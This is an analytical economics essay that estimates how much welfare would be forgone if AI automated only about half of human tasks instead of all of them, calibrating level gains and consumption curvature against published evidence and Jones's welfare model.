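If half of human tasks are automated and the displaced workers find new work, twice as many people do each remaining human task. Output doesn't double initially, because the tasks machines were already doing become a bottleneck until investment removes it. Jones and Tonetti show that when people concentrate on a fraction f of their former tasks, and are equally good at all of them, the effective amount of labor rises by the factor (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). With f at one half and σ at 0.3, this factor is about 2.7. Having twice as many people on each task doubles effective labor, and removing weak links raises it another 35%. Once capital has caught up, output rises by the same factor.

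These adjustments are slow. In American data, only about one in seven unemployed people who find a job moves between cognitive and other occupations. To match this, Korinek and colleagues weight a displaced cognitive worker's search for other kinds of work at 17% of a search for cognitive work. In their most extreme scenario, they lower this to 4%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030.

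Capital also takes time to adjust. In their middle scenario, wages in 2030 would be 5.5% higher than without AI if capital had fully adjusted by then. Because it has not, part of the gain goes to the owners of capital, and wages are only 1.9% higher. In *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from Epoch AI, investment also responds to AI, but rapid expansion is costly.

Free, infinitely productive machines are unrealistic, so suppose that machines do half of labor's tasks at half the cost of a person. After full adjustment, output is 2.3 times as high if σ = 0.3 and 2.6 times as high if σ = 0.5. But this economy needs far more machines, so investment rises from 20% of output to about a third. Consumption, which x measures, therefore rises to only 1.9 and 2.1 times its original level. The results for the two values of σ are close because σ matters much less when the cost saving is moderate.

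Automating research also adds to output, but slowly. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research, so a richer economy does more of it. Each extra 1% of research eventually adds only about 0.35% to the stock of ideas, because new ideas get harder to find. If AI doubled output, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 27% larger, before counting the further research that the resulting growth would fund. Most of that gain would take decades. In their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI.

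They call their estimates of research effects a probable lower bound, because the estimates leave out some ways in which better ideas speed up automation. Jones and Tonetti's growth simulations include that feedback, but cases where it leads to explosive growth belong to the full-automation scenario.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives several reasons to think that the weak-links model understates the gains. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but Coey expects companies to aim research at whatever is holding production back, because they can earn the most there. Jones and Tonetti also treat people and machines as alternatives within each task, so in their model a better computer never makes anyone better at a task people still do, as it could if people and machines did the task together.

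In the weak-links formula, a 19% improvement at all the remaining tasks raises total output by a further 19%. At σ = 0.3, that is the same gain as from infinite productivity in a third of the economy. Coey doesn't estimate how large the improvement would be, and concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. Coey also proposes adding digital workers to make up for the slow growth of human labor, but if they could do the tasks that still need people, the economy would be fully automated.

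### Published estimates

Most published forecasts cover improvements small enough that σ can be ignored. By Hulten's theorem, a standard result, the productivity gain is then roughly the sum of the cost reductions at each task, weighted by the task's share of spending. For AI, this is the product of four numbers. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labor receives 60% of income, AI affects 30% of human work, people use it for 40% of that work, and using it lowers the cost by 0.45 in logarithmic units, or 36%. The product is 0.032, a productivity gain of about 3%.

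The economist Daron Acemoglu uses this approach and, as Jones and Tonetti report, finds less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over the next decade, or under 1% in total. They also report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7% in total. The disagreement is about how much work AI will affect and how much it will save, and has little to do with weak links. Output eventually rises by more than productivity because capital also grows. With labor receiving 60% of income, a 7% gain in productivity eventually raises output by about 12%.

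Korinek and colleagues put such inputs into a full model of the American economy up to 2030 and compare three scenarios with a path without AI. In these scenarios, AI performs 4%, 12% or 30% of human work by 2030, measured by wages, and reduces the cost of that work by 26%, 36% or 55%, respectively. They estimate that AI performed 1.4% of human work in mid-2026.

| Estimate | What it covers | Horizon | Gain over no AI |
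|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Savings on tasks AI affects | 10 years | Under 1% (productivity) |
| Aghion and Bunel | The same, with larger inputs | 10 years | About 7% (productivity) |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI does 4% of human work | 2030 | 1.6% (GDP) |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | AI does 12% of human work | 2030 | 8.3% (GDP) |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI does 30% of human work | 2030 | 32% (GDP) |
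| Epoch AI, σ = 0.5 | AI does all remote work | No date | About 100% (GDP) |
| Epoch AI, σ = 10 | AI does all remote work | No date | Over 900% (GDP) |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They say the modest scenario is close to estimates by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the substantial one is close to the 2023 forecasts of banks and consultancies and to estimates by Aghion and Bunel and the Penn Wharton Budget Model. The median answers in their survey of 10,980 American adults also imply something close to the substantial scenario, but the survey only measures what the public expects.

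The extreme scenario comes closest to partial automation as defined here, and its 32% gain is still growing. GDP is growing at 15% a year by 2030, many displaced workers have no job yet, and capital is still scarce. If everyone had work and capital had fully adjusted, the gain from the same AI would be about 58% according to the model's equations.

Other assumptions also lower the estimate. The model excludes robots and physical work. It also treats AI and human review of a contract as poor substitutes, with the same σ of 0.5 that it uses between entirely different tasks. That value seems too low for routine work, and it creates bottlenecks within tasks as well as between them.

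Barnett's lower estimate combines the weak-links formula with an assumption that half of the displaced workers find other work. With s at 34% and σ at 0.5, the formula alone gives a factor of 1.5, and the workers who find other work raise it to 1.9. He also multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, which brings it to tens of billions, but at this σ the difference between 100 and 1,000 changes the result by less than 1%.

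### A range for x

The short-term forecasts are too low for x because they describe the early years of a technology, and the figures that assume full adjustment are too high because some of the automation they count would have happened anyway.

At Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of 1.7% a year, ordinary automation would cover half of the remaining human tasks in about forty years, and the comparison already includes the resulting growth. AI raises x only if it automates those tasks sooner. Suppose AI takes ten years. Ordinary automation would have covered about 16% of the remaining tasks in that time, and removing its contribution lowers the fully adjusted gain from 2.7 to 2.1 at σ = 0.3, and from 4 to 2.8 at σ = 0.5. If machines only halve the cost of each task, the gain in consumption is about 1.5 at either value of σ.

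A reasonable central value for x is therefore 2, assuming that AI takes over about half of the work people now do within a decade or so, and that workers and capital eventually adjust. If a limit on general systems also kept machines out of much cognitive work, x would be lower.

The low case is 1.2, about what the weak-links formula gives at σ = 0.3 when displaced workers don't find other useful work. This is still more than Acemoglu or Aghion and Bunel expect within ten years. The high case is 4, the fully adjusted figure at σ = 0.5 with no deduction for ordinary automation. It could also represent a society that automates well over half of human work with machines that are merely cheap.

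A value of x = 10 is also worth testing, though it requires much more automation. If people kept 5% of all tasks instead of today's 19%, and workers and capital fully adjusted, output would rise by a factor of 6.7 at σ = 0.3 and 14 at σ = 0.5. These figures include the gains from automation that would have happened anyway. The economy would still be partly automated, but it would have few weak links left.

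## Choosing how fast the value of extra consumption falls

If partial automation doubles consumption, it could provide three quarters of the welfare gain from infinite consumption or almost none of it, depending on the curvature γ. Jones draws his cautious conclusions from γ values of 2 and 3, but most of the evidence suggests a lower value.

### The share a level gain captures

The test of Aguirre's claim compared the gain from raising consumption to x with the gain from infinite consumption. With today's consumption as 1, the first gain is (1 − x^(1−γ))/(γ − 1) units of utility a year and the second, for γ above 1, is 1/(γ − 1). Dividing one by the other gives

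share captured = 1 − x^(1−γ)

Only x and γ matter, so the share is the same whatever level of consumption people start from.

| γ | x = 1.2 | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 10 | Doubling as a share of a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nil | Nil | Nil | Nil | 5% |
| 1 | Nil | Nil | Nil | Nil | 15% |
| 1.25 | 4% | 16% | 29% | 44% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 29% | 50% | 68% | 33% |
| 2 | 17% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 51% |
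| 3 | 31% | 75% | 94% | 99% | 75% |

The share is zero whenever γ is 1 or less, so the last column compares a doubling of consumption with a hundredfold rise, which would take about 48 years at 10% growth. This comparison is more useful when γ is close to 1, because utility is then too far below its ceiling for the ceiling to matter much. At γ = 1.1, consumption would have to rise a thousandfold to capture half of the possible gain.

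The share of the total gain captured by doubling consumption understates how much γ matters, because a lower γ also makes the total gain larger. After a doubling, infinite consumption could still add 0.125 units of utility a year at γ = 3, 0.5 at γ = 2 and 1.4 at γ = 1.5. A year of life today is worth 6 of these units. Lowering γ from 2 to 1.5 almost triples the remaining gain, although the share captured falls only from 50% to 29%.

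### Choices under risk

Suppose a coin toss would either double or cut your income for life. With a γ of 1, you would accept the bet if the cut was no more than 50%. The largest acceptable cut is 33% with a γ of 2, 24% with a γ of 3, and 7% with a γ of 10.

Economists rarely observe bets this large, so many estimate γ from how household spending moves with the returns on shares and other assets. A household with a higher γ needs more extra return to hold an asset that loses value in bad times. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 of these estimates from 92 studies. The earlier version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), gives a median of 1.3 for studies in economics journals and 18 for those in finance journals.

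These figures are too high because researchers tend to publish only large, statistically significant estimates. Elminejad and colleagues calculate that this makes the average estimate about seven times too large. After correcting for it, they get a mean of 1 in economics and, depending on the correction method, 2 to 7 in finance.

Many economic models use much higher values. The most common is 10, and many modelers justify it by citing a 1985 article in which Mehra and Prescott called 10 a reasonable upper bound. A high γ helps a model explain why shares have paid so much more than safe assets, but this may have little to do with how much people would enjoy being richer.

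Decisions about risk also reflect more than falling marginal utility, since some people hate to lose. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that if falling marginal utility were the only reason people turn down moderate bets, they would have to be implausibly cautious about large ones. Estimates from risky choices are therefore likely to overstate how fast marginal utility falls between two levels of wealth.

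### Working hours

Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, estimates γ from how much people choose to work. Suppose a worker's hourly wage rises by 1%. Each hour of work now buys 1% more, which is a reason to work longer. But the worker is also 1% richer, so each extra dollar is worth γ% less. The reward for an hour's work therefore changes by (1 − γ)%. If γ were 3, the reward would fall by 2%, and people would cut their hours sharply as their wages rose.

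The calculation is slightly different for workers with income from savings or a spouse, because a 1% wage rise increases their total income by less than 1%. If this other income is half as large as their earnings, which is roughly the American average, hours that don't respond to wages imply a γ of 1.5.

Chetty applied a more general formula to 33 sets of estimates, including evidence from lottery winnings, tax reforms and the long decline in working hours. The resulting values of γ averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.15 to 1.78. This method could understate γ if work makes people want to consume more, for instance because they buy lunch near the office. But spending falls only modestly when people lose their jobs, become disabled or retire, and allowing for this raises the mean to just 0.97. For γ to be well above 2, higher wages would have to reduce working hours more than any of the 33 sets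 of estimates suggests.

The long decline in working hours is the most relevant part of this evidence because it covers the largest rise in living standards. It implies a somewhat higher γ than the studies of individual workers do, but still no more than about 2. Over the same century, new goods such as cars, television and air travel gave people a reason to keep working, so γ for a fixed set of goods could be higher than working hours suggest.

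### Saving and taxes

People with a high γ want to consume about the same amount every year, so a higher interest rate does little to make them postpone spending. In the standard utility function, γ is the inverse of how strongly they respond to the interest rate. British data from 1975 to 2011 imply a γ of about 1.6. The weighted average across 158 sets of American and British results, most of them from studies of saving, is also 1.6, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 2.05.

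The evidence is weaker than that interval suggests. Of the individual estimates from saving, 14% are negative, which would mean that people value an extra dollar more as they get richer, and 26% are above 5. A review by Havranek (2015), which corrects for publication bias, estimates the response to interest rates at about one third, which implies a γ of 3. The studies behind the two averages overlap, but one is an average of γ and the other is an average of its inverse, which can give quite different answers when the estimates are so scattered.

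Elminejad and colleagues cite Havranek's result as a reason not to treat their own mean of 1 as support for logarithmic utility. Logarithmic utility requires both risk aversion and the response to interest rates to equal 1, but the response seems to be much smaller.

Economists can also estimate γ from income tax rates, if they assume that governments try to take the same amount of utility from everyone. With logarithmic utility, that means taking the same percentage of everyone's income. With a higher γ, the rich have to pay a larger percentage. The formula is

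γ = log(1 − marginal tax rate) / log(1 − average tax rate)

If governments set income tax so that everyone sacrifices the same amount of welfare, a tax rate of 20% on a person's whole income and 30% on their last dollar implies a γ of 1.6. British tax rates in the 2000s give about 1.5, and the rates an average worker faced between 1948 and 2007 give nearly the same. However, governments also set taxes to win elections and to avoid discouraging work, and nobody can check whether they were aiming for equal sacrifice, so this estimate deserves little weight.

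### Reported wellbeing and direct questions

Surveys that ask people how happy or satisfied they are come closest to measuring utility directly. *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) used six such surveys, which together cover more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, to estimate how quickly the extra happiness that comes with extra income shrinks as people get richer. The six estimates of γ ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26, and different groups within the population gave similar results. If γ is 1.26, doubling consumption captures 16% of the possible gain.

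The six surveys agree impressively well, but they share the same weaknesses. Someone who already answers 10 out of 10 on a happiness scale can't report any improvement, which could make γ look higher than it is. Layard and colleagues checked for distortions in how people turn their feelings into numbers and found only a small one. Correcting for it lowered the estimate to 1.24. Richer people may also be happier partly because they are richer than their neighbors, and a general rise in consumption would not give them that advantage.

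People's answers also depend heavily on the kind of choice a researcher asks about. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* reports median values of γ ranging from 0.6 to 13.2 for hypothetical choices. Values were highest for questions about altruism, followed by risk, inequality and the timing of consumption. Someone with a high γ on one question about risk usually had a high γ on the others, but the correlation between a person's answers about risk and about inequality was only about 0.3.

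This is awkward for a calculation that uses one γ for everything. When we compare two futures, γ represents how much better a richer life is. When we work out the acceptable risk of extinction, it also represents people's attitude to gambling. Evidence from wellbeing and working hours is more relevant to comparing futures, while evidence from risky choices is more relevant to the extinction risk, unless those choices mostly reflect a dislike of losing that people would reject on reflection.

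Official guidance on γ varies. The British Treasury has used 1 to discount future benefits and about 1.3, a figure from Layard and colleagues, to compare gains to rich and poor people. Advisers to the French government recommended 2 for discounting. When Drupp and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 specialists in discounting, the median answer was 1 and the mean was 1.3.

| Evidence | Estimate of γ | Share a doubling captures |
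|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 0.7 to 1, and at most about 2 | Nil, and at most about 50% |
| Risky assets, economics journals | 1 | Nil |
| Reported wellbeing | 1.26 | 16% |
| British income taxes | 1.5 | 29% |
| Mostly saving, average γ | 1.6 | 34% |
| Saving, corrected for publication bias | 3 | 75% |
| Risky assets, finance journals | 2 to 7 | 50% to 98% |

### A test from the value of life

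We can also test values of γ against what people pay for safety. In the model, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars, which is the utility of the year divided by the utility of one more dollar. Suppose consumption rises by 1%. The utility of a dollar falls by γ%, which raises the dollar value of the year by γ%. The year itself also becomes slightly better. Because it is worth six times a year's consumption, its utility rises by a sixth of 1%. The value of a year of life therefore rises with income with an elasticity of

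γ + 1/6

This is about 1.2 at γ = 1, 1.7 at γ = 1.5 and 2.2 at γ = 2. *When GDP Misleads*, a preliminary set of slides by Trammell and Jones (2026), reports that meta-analyses put the actual elasticity between 0.7 and 1.5. Subtracting 1/6 gives γ between about 0.5 and 1.3. Even at the top of that range, a doubling captures only about a fifth of the possible gain.

At γ = 2, someone with twice the average income should pay 4.3 times as much as the average person for the same reduction in risk, compared with 2.2 times at γ = 1. The meta-analyses suggest 1.6 to 2.8 times. A higher value of life would only shrink the 1/6, so γ still couldn't be greater than the elasticity. Chetty credits Louis Kaplow with a similar argument in 2005, that rich people would pay far more than they do to protect their lives if the marginal utility of other goods fell quickly.

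One reply is that the studies understate the elasticity. Many of them compare how much extra pay workers with different incomes get for dangerous jobs at a single point in time. A worker's pay this year is only a rough guide to what they will consume over a lifetime, and using a rough measure of income makes the effect of income look smaller. Workers who take dangerous jobs may also differ from others in how much they mind danger.

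Evidence on how the VSL changes over time avoids some of these problems. Trammell and Jones combine Costa and Kahn's (2004) estimates for 1940 to 1980 with the $13.7 million the US Department of Transportation now uses. After inflation, the VSL grew by 4.3% a year from 1940 to 1980, about twice as fast as consumption if consumption grew at its usual 2%. That fits a γ of 2. But from 1980 to 2024 the VSL grew by only 0.4% a year, which is too slow for any value of γ considered here. Over the whole period it grew by 2.2% a year, which implies an elasticity of about 1.1 and a γ just below 1.

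Some of the slowdown after 1980 may not be real, because the two parts of the series come from different sources. Growth was also uneven before then, at 1.1% a year in the 1950s and 8.8% in the 1960s. The full series doesn't support a γ of 2, although someone could defend that value by using only the first forty years.

Critics can also reject the test by arguing that people don't weigh small risks of death as the model assumes. They may well be right, but the model's estimate that a year of life is worth six years' consumption also relies on the VSL, and the acceptable risk of extinction depends on that estimate. Someone could accept the average VSL and reject how it varies with income, but they would need to explain why people's choices are informative about the average and not about the variation.

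Even more strangely, a high γ makes the model treat poor people's lives as worse than death. If γ is 2 and a year of life at average American consumption has a utility of 6, utility is zero at a consumption of about $5,700 a year and negative below that. The threshold is $11,100 at γ = 3, $2,500 at γ = 1.5 and $100 at γ = 1. Living standards in the least developed countries are about a fiftieth of American ones, or $800 a year, so γ would have to be below about 1.2 for the model to count an average life there as worth living.

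People in those countries do value their lives, so either γ is close to 1 or it varies with income. It could be low for the poor and higher for the rich, in which case utility might still have a ceiling.

### Beyond the range of the evidence

A hundred times the average American's consumption is $4 million a year. None of these studies shows how much an extra dollar is worth to a population living at that level. Even the historical record covers a much smaller change, since Jones estimates that American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

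Some very rich people spend $4 million a year. Trammell and Jones suggest that the marginal utility of spending may be close to zero for Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos, but they offer this as an illustration and don't measure it. The very rich are also a poor guide to a world where everyone is rich, because much of what they buy is other people's time. A whole population could not have large household staffs unless machines did the work.

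A value of γ that fits all the evidence at ordinary incomes could still give the wrong upper limit on utility. Suppose γ is exactly 1 up to ten times today's consumption and 2 above that. Economists studying today's incomes would correctly find logarithmic utility there, but would wrongly conclude that utility has no limit. Raising consumption tenfold would add 2.3 units of utility, and all further growth would add at most 1 more. Doubling consumption would therefore capture 21% of the possible gain, whereas the formula for logarithmic utility implies that it would capture none.

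Now suppose the reverse, with γ at 2 up to ten times today's consumption and 1 above that. Studies would imply a ceiling on utility that doesn't exist. This mistake would matter less, because utility would rise very slowly at high incomes. Going from ten to a thousand times today's consumption would add 0.46 units of utility, slightly less than the first doubling adds.

Any result for infinite consumption therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can test. Results for a finite rise are less sensitive to that assumption, so it makes sense to compare partial automation with several decades of 10% growth as well as with a singularity.

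Jones prefers a γ above 1 for a different reason. If γ is 1 or less, society should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds "unappealing". He also notes that much of the economics literature uses values above 1. Most people would probably find that trade unappealing too, but this is an objection to unlimited utility and doesn't show that γ is 2 at current incomes. If γ were 1 at current incomes and rose to 2 at very high incomes, society would also not have to accept the trade.

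### Values to use

A γ of 1.5 is a reasonable central choice. It is higher than the evidence from wellbeing and the value of life suggests, but close to the average from studies of saving. It also allows for the possibility that γ rises with income. If γ = 1.5 and x = 2, partial automation captures 29% of the possible gain, so Aguirre's claim that it would secure nearly all of the gain looks wrong.

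The calculation should also use γ = 1 and γ = 2. A value of 2 is about the highest consistent with evidence on working hours, and the lowest at which Jones reaches his cautious conclusions. A value of 3 is useful mainly for comparison with his results, though Havranek's review of saving gives it some support.

It is better to report the results for each γ separately than to average them by probability, because the lowest γ would dominate the average. Suppose γ is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Going from a doubling of consumption to a hundredfold rise would add 3.9 units of utility a year if γ is 1 and 0.5 if γ is 2. The average is 2.2, and nearly 90% of it comes from the case where γ is 1. With a singularity, any nonzero probability that γ is 1 or less makes the average infinite.

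## Calculating the welfare forgone

Given ranges for the level gain x and the curvature γ, we can add up the utility of each future over all its years and take the difference. Jones has a formula for the sum, but we need to add a future with partial automation and a date at which the loss begins.

### Jones's welfare function

Jones defines welfare as the discounted utility of everyone alive now or later. Suppose consumption starts at c₀ and grows at a constant rate g. When γ is above 1, welfare per person alive today is

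U = ū/r − c₀^(1−γ) / [(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)]

where r is the effective discount rate. The first term is the welfare people would have if they lived at the utility ceiling from today onward. The second is the shortfall, the discounted total of how far below the ceiling they really live. Faster growth reduces the shortfall because utility gets close to the ceiling sooner. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and the formula becomes

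U = (ū + log c₀)/r + g/r²

As before, r and ordinary growth are both 2% a year, and a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Half of r is the 1% annual risk of death, which works like impatience because people are less likely to be alive in later years. If we ignore births, U is one person's expected lifetime utility, which is the easiest way to read the totals below.

One unit of U is the value of an extra $40,000, a year's average consumption, if each of those dollars were worth as much as the next dollar is today. We can use this to check the calibration against estimates of the VSL, which Trammell and Jones show equals lifetime utility divided by the marginal utility of consumption. At γ = 2 and without AI, lifetime utility is 325 units, so the model implies a VSL of $13 million. This is higher than the $10 million Jones started from because he divided the $10 million by forty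 remaining years, while a constant 1% annual risk of death gives people a hundred years on average. But it is close to the $13.7 million that the Department of Transportation uses, so the calibration looks reasonable.

An extension of Jones's model, written for effective altruists, describes a version with two discount rates, one for people's own later years and one for future generations. A government that gave all generations nearly equal weight could then set the second rate close to zero. With a single rate, doing this would also change how people weigh their own later years.

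### Adding a third future

At γ = 2, with today's consumption as 1, the ceiling ū is 7 and the formula simplifies to

U = 350 − 1/(0.02 + g)

An immediate level gain x divides the shortfall by x. All the figures for level gains below are new arithmetic on Jones's formula.

| Future (γ = 2) | Calculation | Lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 2% growth | 350 − 1/0.04 | 325 |
| Doubling today, then 2% growth | 350 − (1/2)/0.04 | 337.5 |
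| Permanent 10% growth from today | 350 − 1/0.12 | 341.7 |
| Singularity today | 350 − 0 | 350 |

The doubling is worth 12.5 units, half of what the singularity is worth and three quarters of what permanent 10% growth is worth. Stopping at the doubling would mean giving up 4.2 units compared with 10% growth, or 12.5 compared with the singularity.

In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) writes that infinite growth "barely changes the results" compared with 10% growth. This is a fair description of the totals, which differ by only 2.4%, but not of the loss from stopping at a doubling, which is three times as large if the alternative is a singularity than if it is 10% growth. The loss relative to 10% growth is also quite sensitive to the size of the level gain, because it is the difference between two numbers that are close together.

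The results for other values of γ are as follows.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, 2% growth | 350 | 333.3 | 325 | 316.7 |
| Doubling today, then 2% growth | 384.7 | 352.9 | 337.5 | 322.9 |
| Permanent 10% growth from today | 550 | 371.4 | 341.7 | 322.7 |
| Singularity today | Infinite | 400 | 350 | 325 |
| Level gain worth as much as 10% growth | 55-fold | 5.4-fold | 3.0-fold | 1.9-fold |

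The bottom row gives the level gain at which people would be indifferent between the gain, followed by ordinary growth, and permanent 10% growth without it. For γ above 1, the two futures have the same shortfall when

x^(γ−1) = (0.02 + 0.10(γ − 1)) / (0.02 + 0.02(γ − 1))

At γ = 2, the right-hand side is 0.12/0.04, so x is 3. With logarithmic utility, log x equals the difference in growth rates divided by the discount rate, 0.08/0.02 = 4, so x is about 55.

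At γ = 2, tripling consumption once could be as good as growing at 10% forever. The tripled economy stays ahead for about fourteen years, and these early years are discounted least. By the time the other economy overtakes it, both are rich enough that the difference adds little utility. At γ = 1, the difference keeps adding utility however rich both economies become, so the one-time gain has to be 55-fold, which keeps that economy ahead for about fifty years.

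At γ = 3, a doubling is slightly better than permanent 10% growth. At γ = 2, so is a fourfold gain, which is the high estimate for partial automation, and a tenfold gain is better even at γ = 1.5. But nobody faces the choice these comparisons assume, so they support Aguirre's position less strongly than they appear to.

### When the loss begins

An economy that automated everything would first automate half of everything, so people would get the doubling whether or not automation stopped there. The two futures are identical until some date T, when the loss begins.

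Suppose both futures include the doubling. At date T, one of them reaches a singularity while the other continues to grow at 2%. At γ = 2, people in the second future are below the utility ceiling by (1/x)e^(−0.02t) in year t. Discounting multiplies this by another e^(−0.02t). Adding up all the years after T gives

loss = (25/x) × e^(−0.04T)

With x = 2, the loss is 12.5 units if T is today, 5.6 if T is 20 years away, and 0.6 if it is 75 years away. The loss shrinks by 4% for each year before the paths diverge. Half of that decline comes from discounting and half from ordinary growth, which makes people richer by T and so leaves them less to gain.

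If full automation brings permanent 10% growth from date T instead of a singularity, the 25 in the formula becomes 16.7. The loss is then 8.3 units if T is today, twice the 4.2 in the first table. The first table understated the loss because it compared 10% growth starting from today's living standards with ordinary growth starting from double those standards.

The next table gives the loss when both futures include a doubling by date T.

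| What full automation brings | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth from today | 200 | 26.9 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| 10% growth from year 20 | 134 | 14.8 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 10% growth from year 75 | 45 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Singularity today | Infinite | 47.1 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Singularity in year 20 | Infinite | 25.9 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Singularity in year 75 | Infinite | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.02 |

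With logarithmic utility, the loss doesn't depend on x, because every doubling adds the same amount of utility. The argument that partial automation leaves less to gain therefore works only when γ is above 1.

The speed of the doubling doesn't affect the welfare forgone, as long as the doubling is complete by T, because both futures share it. Speed does affect the value of partial automation relative to no AI. At γ = 2, a doubling spread evenly over ten years adds 10.5 units, compared with 12.5 for an immediate doubling.

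A fairer test of Aguirre's claim is how much of the total gain over a world without AI comes from the doubling. If full automation would bring 10% growth from today, the doubling provides 60% of the gain at γ = 2, 42% at γ = 1.5, and 15% at γ = 1. If the faster growth starts only in year 20, the shares rise to 77%, 57% and 21%. With a start in year 75, they are 97%, 87% and 44%. "Nearly all" is thus correct at γ = 2 if the faster growth is most of a century away, but wrong at γ = 1 in every case here.

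### Which date to use

The 75-year figure comes from the simulation by Jones and Tonetti in which machines keep their past lead over people. It is right for a permanent technological barrier but too late for a legal limit, which could start to restrict automation much sooner.

In their faster simulation, based on the computer industry, income becomes infinite about forty years after the 2020 starting point. They also give a shortcut for that date,

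1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth)

which yields only 23 years. The shortcut compresses a system with two moving parts into one equation, and they describe it as a rough approximation. A T of 20 is a reasonable middle value for a limit that a government adopts soon, because even without the limit, machines would need time to take over the remaining tasks and build up the capital for rapid growth. Someone who expects that to happen within a few years should use the figures for today.

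Growth could also speed up in stages. If a doubled economy grew at 10% for twenty years and then reached a singularity, stopping at the doubling today would forgo 8.7 units of welfare at γ = 2. If growth stayed at 10% forever without a singularity, the loss would be 8.3 units. The singularity adds only 0.4 units because twenty years of fast growth would already have brought people close to the ceiling on utility.

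The growth rate matters just as little at γ = 2. If growth were 30% from today onward, which is the minimum Bayesian Investor expects by 2040, the loss would be 10.9 units instead of 8.3. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the loss would rise from 200 to 700. The dispute between economists and AI optimists over how fast growth would be therefore matters here mainly if γ is close to 1.

### Which years the loss falls in

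At γ = 2, 55% of the loss relative to an immediate singularity occurs in the first 20 years and 95% in the first 75. Most people alive today would live through much of it. With logarithmic utility, only 6% of the loss relative to permanent 10% growth occurs in the first 20 years, and more than half occurs after year 75. By then, consumption per person in the fast-growing economy would be about 1,800 times its starting level.

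The result for γ = 1 therefore depends on growth too far in the future to forecast sensibly. If the 10% growth lasted forty years and then returned to 2%, the loss would fall from 200 units to 110 at γ = 1, but only from 26.9 to 25.3 at γ = 1.5, and it would hardly change at γ = 2. For any γ near 1, the estimate that limits fast growth to forty years is more credible, though even 110 units is an enormous loss.

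The timing also determines how much welfare is lost under a temporary limit. At γ = 2, postponing full automation by D years causes a share 1 − e^(−0.04D) of the loss from a permanent limit. That share is 18% for a five-year limit and 70% for a thirty-year limit. With logarithmic utility and 10% growth, the shares are 10% and 45%. The loss from a long delay is therefore small relative to the permanent loss only when γ is low, and the permanent loss is then very large. When γ is high, a thirty-year delay causes most of the permanent loss, but that loss is small.

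### A lower discount rate

If the alternative is a singularity and γ = 2, the loss from stopping at a doubling today is 12.5 units at a 2% discount rate, 16.7 at 1%, and 25 with no discounting. The loss stays finite even without discounting because people in the distant future will be close to the utility ceiling even without a singularity, so they lose almost nothing.

This reasoning fails with logarithmic utility. At a 1% discount rate, the loss relative to permanent 10% growth is 800 units, four times as large as at 2%. As the discount rate approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. Concern for future generations is therefore a strong reason not to stop if γ is 1 and the fast growth lasts, but a weak one if γ is 2.

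### If growth slows after the level gain

All the figures so far assume that growth returns to 2% after the doubling. If it fell immediately to 0.5%, Jones and Tonetti's guess for an economy with permanent weak links, the value of the partial-automation future at γ = 2 would be

350 − (1/2)/0.025 = 330

The doubling would then be worth only 5 units more than a future without AI, instead of 12.5. The loss compared with an immediate singularity would rise from 12.5 to 20.

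At γ = 1, lifetime utility would be 347, below the 350 for a world without AI. But a world without AI would probably run into the same weak links, so it is fairest to assume the same long-run growth rate in both worlds. The doubling then adds 35 units of lifetime utility, as before.

An immediate slowdown is also too pessimistic an assumption for a limit on general systems, because other automation would continue. If growth stayed at 2% for forty years and then fell to 0.5%, lifetime utility at γ = 2 would be 336, only 1.5 units lower than without the slowdown. The slowdown matters much more if γ is low, because distant years then contribute more of the total utility.

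The slowdown increases the welfare forgone, counteracting the timing correction. With x = 2 and γ = 2, a singularity in year 20 is worth 5.6 units more than continued 2% growth and 9.0 units more than growth that falls to 0.5% in that year. The larger figure is the appropriate one if weak links are permanent.

### Choosing the units

A loss of 12.5 units is hard for most people to interpret, and putting it in more familiar terms can make it sound trivial or unlimited. The next table translates three of the losses at γ = 2. In each case, the society that stops has twice today's consumption.

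| The loss expressed as | Singularity today | 10% growth from today | Singularity in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 12.5 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Share of lifetime utility | 3.7% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Years of life at today's consumption | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Permanent rise in consumption that would compensate | Infinite | 200% | 82% |
| Cash today that would compensate, per person | No sum is enough | $4.0 million | $1.6 million |

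The loss is a small share of lifetime utility because most of that utility comes from being alive at an ordinary standard of living, but even a small share can be worth a lot. In the extension of Jones's model, the estimated effect of a six-month pause in deploying AI ranges from a loss of about 0.4% of the value of the future to a gain of 3.27%, depending mainly on the discount rate, γ and how much safer the pause makes AI. Its author calls the loss "very bad". On the scale used here, 0.4% of lifetime utility without AI is 1.3 units, or about eleven weeks of life.

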